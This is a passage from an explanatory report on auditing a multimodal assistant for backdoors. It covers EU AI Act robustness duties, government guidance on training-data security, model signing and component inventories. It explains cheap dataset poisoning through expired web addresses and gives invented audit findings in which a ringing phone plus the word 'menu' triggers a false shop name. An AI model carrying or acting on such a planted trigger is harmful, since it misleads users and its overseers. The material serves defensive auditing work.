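| Stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

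The third row gives the company a legal reason to date every change to its system map, because a new connector or fusion method might count as a significant change. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply. Until the committee publishes them, an auditor can report which tests address Article 15 but can't cite an official pass mark.

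The article covers errors and faults in paragraph 4 and, separately, attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter a system in paragraph 5. By contrast, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that machine-learning research on robustness covers unintended changes in output whether accidents or attacks cause them. A natural trojan seems to fit paragraph 4 and a planted backdoor paragraph 5. An auditor often can't tell which they have found, so it is safer to report the finding under both.

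Paragraph 4 also suggests backup systems for robustness. A second sensor may help with ordinary faults, but the attacks on camera-LiDAR detectors showed that it doesn't guarantee protection against a compromised input.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises some AI systems directly, can inspect and copy data and order an operator to keep documents. It can also fine operators for supplying misleading information. A national authority may supervise the company instead, but the company should still keep the test inputs, controls and model versions used to produce each result. It should also avoid claiming that the assistant is "free of backdoors".

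### Government guidance on training data

*AI Data Security* (2025) is non-binding guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends recording where data came from, hashing it, and having whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. It also advises users to ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data, to clean the data before every round of training or fine-tuning, and to test again whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. The certificate covers only known compromised data, so a supplier that hasn't noticed the poisoning can still sign it honestly.

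According to the agencies, taking over enough expired web addresses to poison a public dataset can cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one large dataset. If the dataset's publisher provides hashes, the user can detect replaced files. The company's contractor scraped websites directly, so there may be no earlier hashes to compare with. Hashing the files on arrival can detect only changes made after that.

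For scraped data, the agencies suggest trusting an image-caption pair only when it appears on many different websites. This makes poisoning harder for someone who owns a single site, but it could remove most of the company's 200,000 items if few of them appear elsewhere. It also selects for repeated pairs, and a repeated birthday-cake picture in Conceptual Captions accidentally produced a backdoor. If the company uses this rule, it should keep only one copy of each pair that passes.

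Two other recommendations are weak against backdoors. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned samples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data hardly reduced a backdoor's success rate. The agencies also say that sudden changes in a model's performance are more likely to indicate an attack than gradual ones, but a backdoor may cause no noticeable change.

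### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a file to whoever signed it and shows whether anyone has changed the file since. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, explains how this works for a model:

1. The supplier calculates a hash for every file, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and puts the hashes in one list.
2. The supplier signs the list.
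3. The customer checks that the signature belongs to a supplier it trusts.
4. The customer recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list.

One signature should cover all the files because a change outside the weights can matter too. For instance, someone could change only the assistant's setting for resizing pictures, which might let a trigger through. CoSAI recommends checking the signature after download and again just before loading the model.

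A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe. A contractor can poison an adapter and then sign it, and every signature check will pass. The signature does make it hard for the contractor to deny having supplied that adapter. Likewise, when a supplier signs a statement about how it trained a model or how well the model scored on a test, the customer knows who made the statement but still has to decide whether to believe it.

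If a supplier signs a model only at publication, an insider could alter it between training and signing, and the signature would still be valid. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. Fine-tuning a model or compressing its weights creates new files, which need a new signature.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software that signs models of any format or size. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. If the small company that made the connector doesn't sign it, the assistant's developer can sign it on arrival. The developer can then detect later changes to the connector, but not any made before it arrived.

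A component inventory is a machine-readable version of the system map. Software companies keep such lists, called software bills of materials, often in a standard format named SPDX. For each component, the company should record the version, hash, supplier, parent model, known training data and signature. If researchers later find a backdoor in a public encoder, the company can quickly see which of its products contain it. CoSAI describes a more advanced stage in which each signature also refers to the components a model came from, so a customer can trace the model back through several suppliers.

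### Sample findings

These invented findings show how the company's auditors might report their results. The auditors had the weights of every component and all the scraped items, but not the original training data for the encoder or language model. In the calibration exercise, they found 10 of 16 hidden backdoors and wrongly flagged 1 of 8 clean copies.

| Stage | Tested | Found | Still unknown |
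|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped items | Sources and hashes of all files; mismatches and outliers among the pictures | 38 recordings from one website, all with a ringing phone and the same false shop name in the answer | Whether other recordings contain triggers, since no screening method has been tested on sound |
| Connector | A replacement trained on trusted data | It scored within one point, and the company adopted it | Nothing further about the old connector, which is no longer in use |
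| Adapter and tuning run | Three repeats of the tuning from the same files | The delivered adapter was within the normal range | Whether the files contain other poison, which the repeats would have reproduced |
| Language model | Hash and a scan for text triggers | The hash matched, and no candidate trigger worked | Whether the developer trained it on poisoned text |
| Encoder | Hash, and five picture and five sound triggers | The hash matched, and no trigger had an unusual effect | Its response to other triggers |
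| Finished assistant | Five triggers per input in all 215 combinations, with 300 inputs each | A ringing phone with the word "menu" produced the false shop name in 41 of 300 answers; neither did so alone | Its response to other triggers, and whether someone planted this one |

The same pair also worked when the auditors added any of the five picture triggers. The other 209 combinations never produced a suspicious output, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate of such outputs for each combination. The company removed the 38 recordings and repeated the tuning. In a full retest, none of the 215 combinations activated the backdoor. The auditors conclude that they can no longer reproduce the backdoor with these triggers, but they do not certify that the assistant has no other backdoors.

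The company must repeat the affected tests, and all the combination tests on the finished assistant, after any of these changes:

- new tuning data, user feedback used for training, or a new adapter
- a new version of the encoder, connector or language model, including a compressed version
- a change to the prompt template, picture resizing or sound resampling
- a new type of input, or permission to combine inputs that users previously had to submit separately
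- permission for the assistant to run commands, send messages or use other software
- a repair to any component, or a newly published attack that the test plan doesn't cover.
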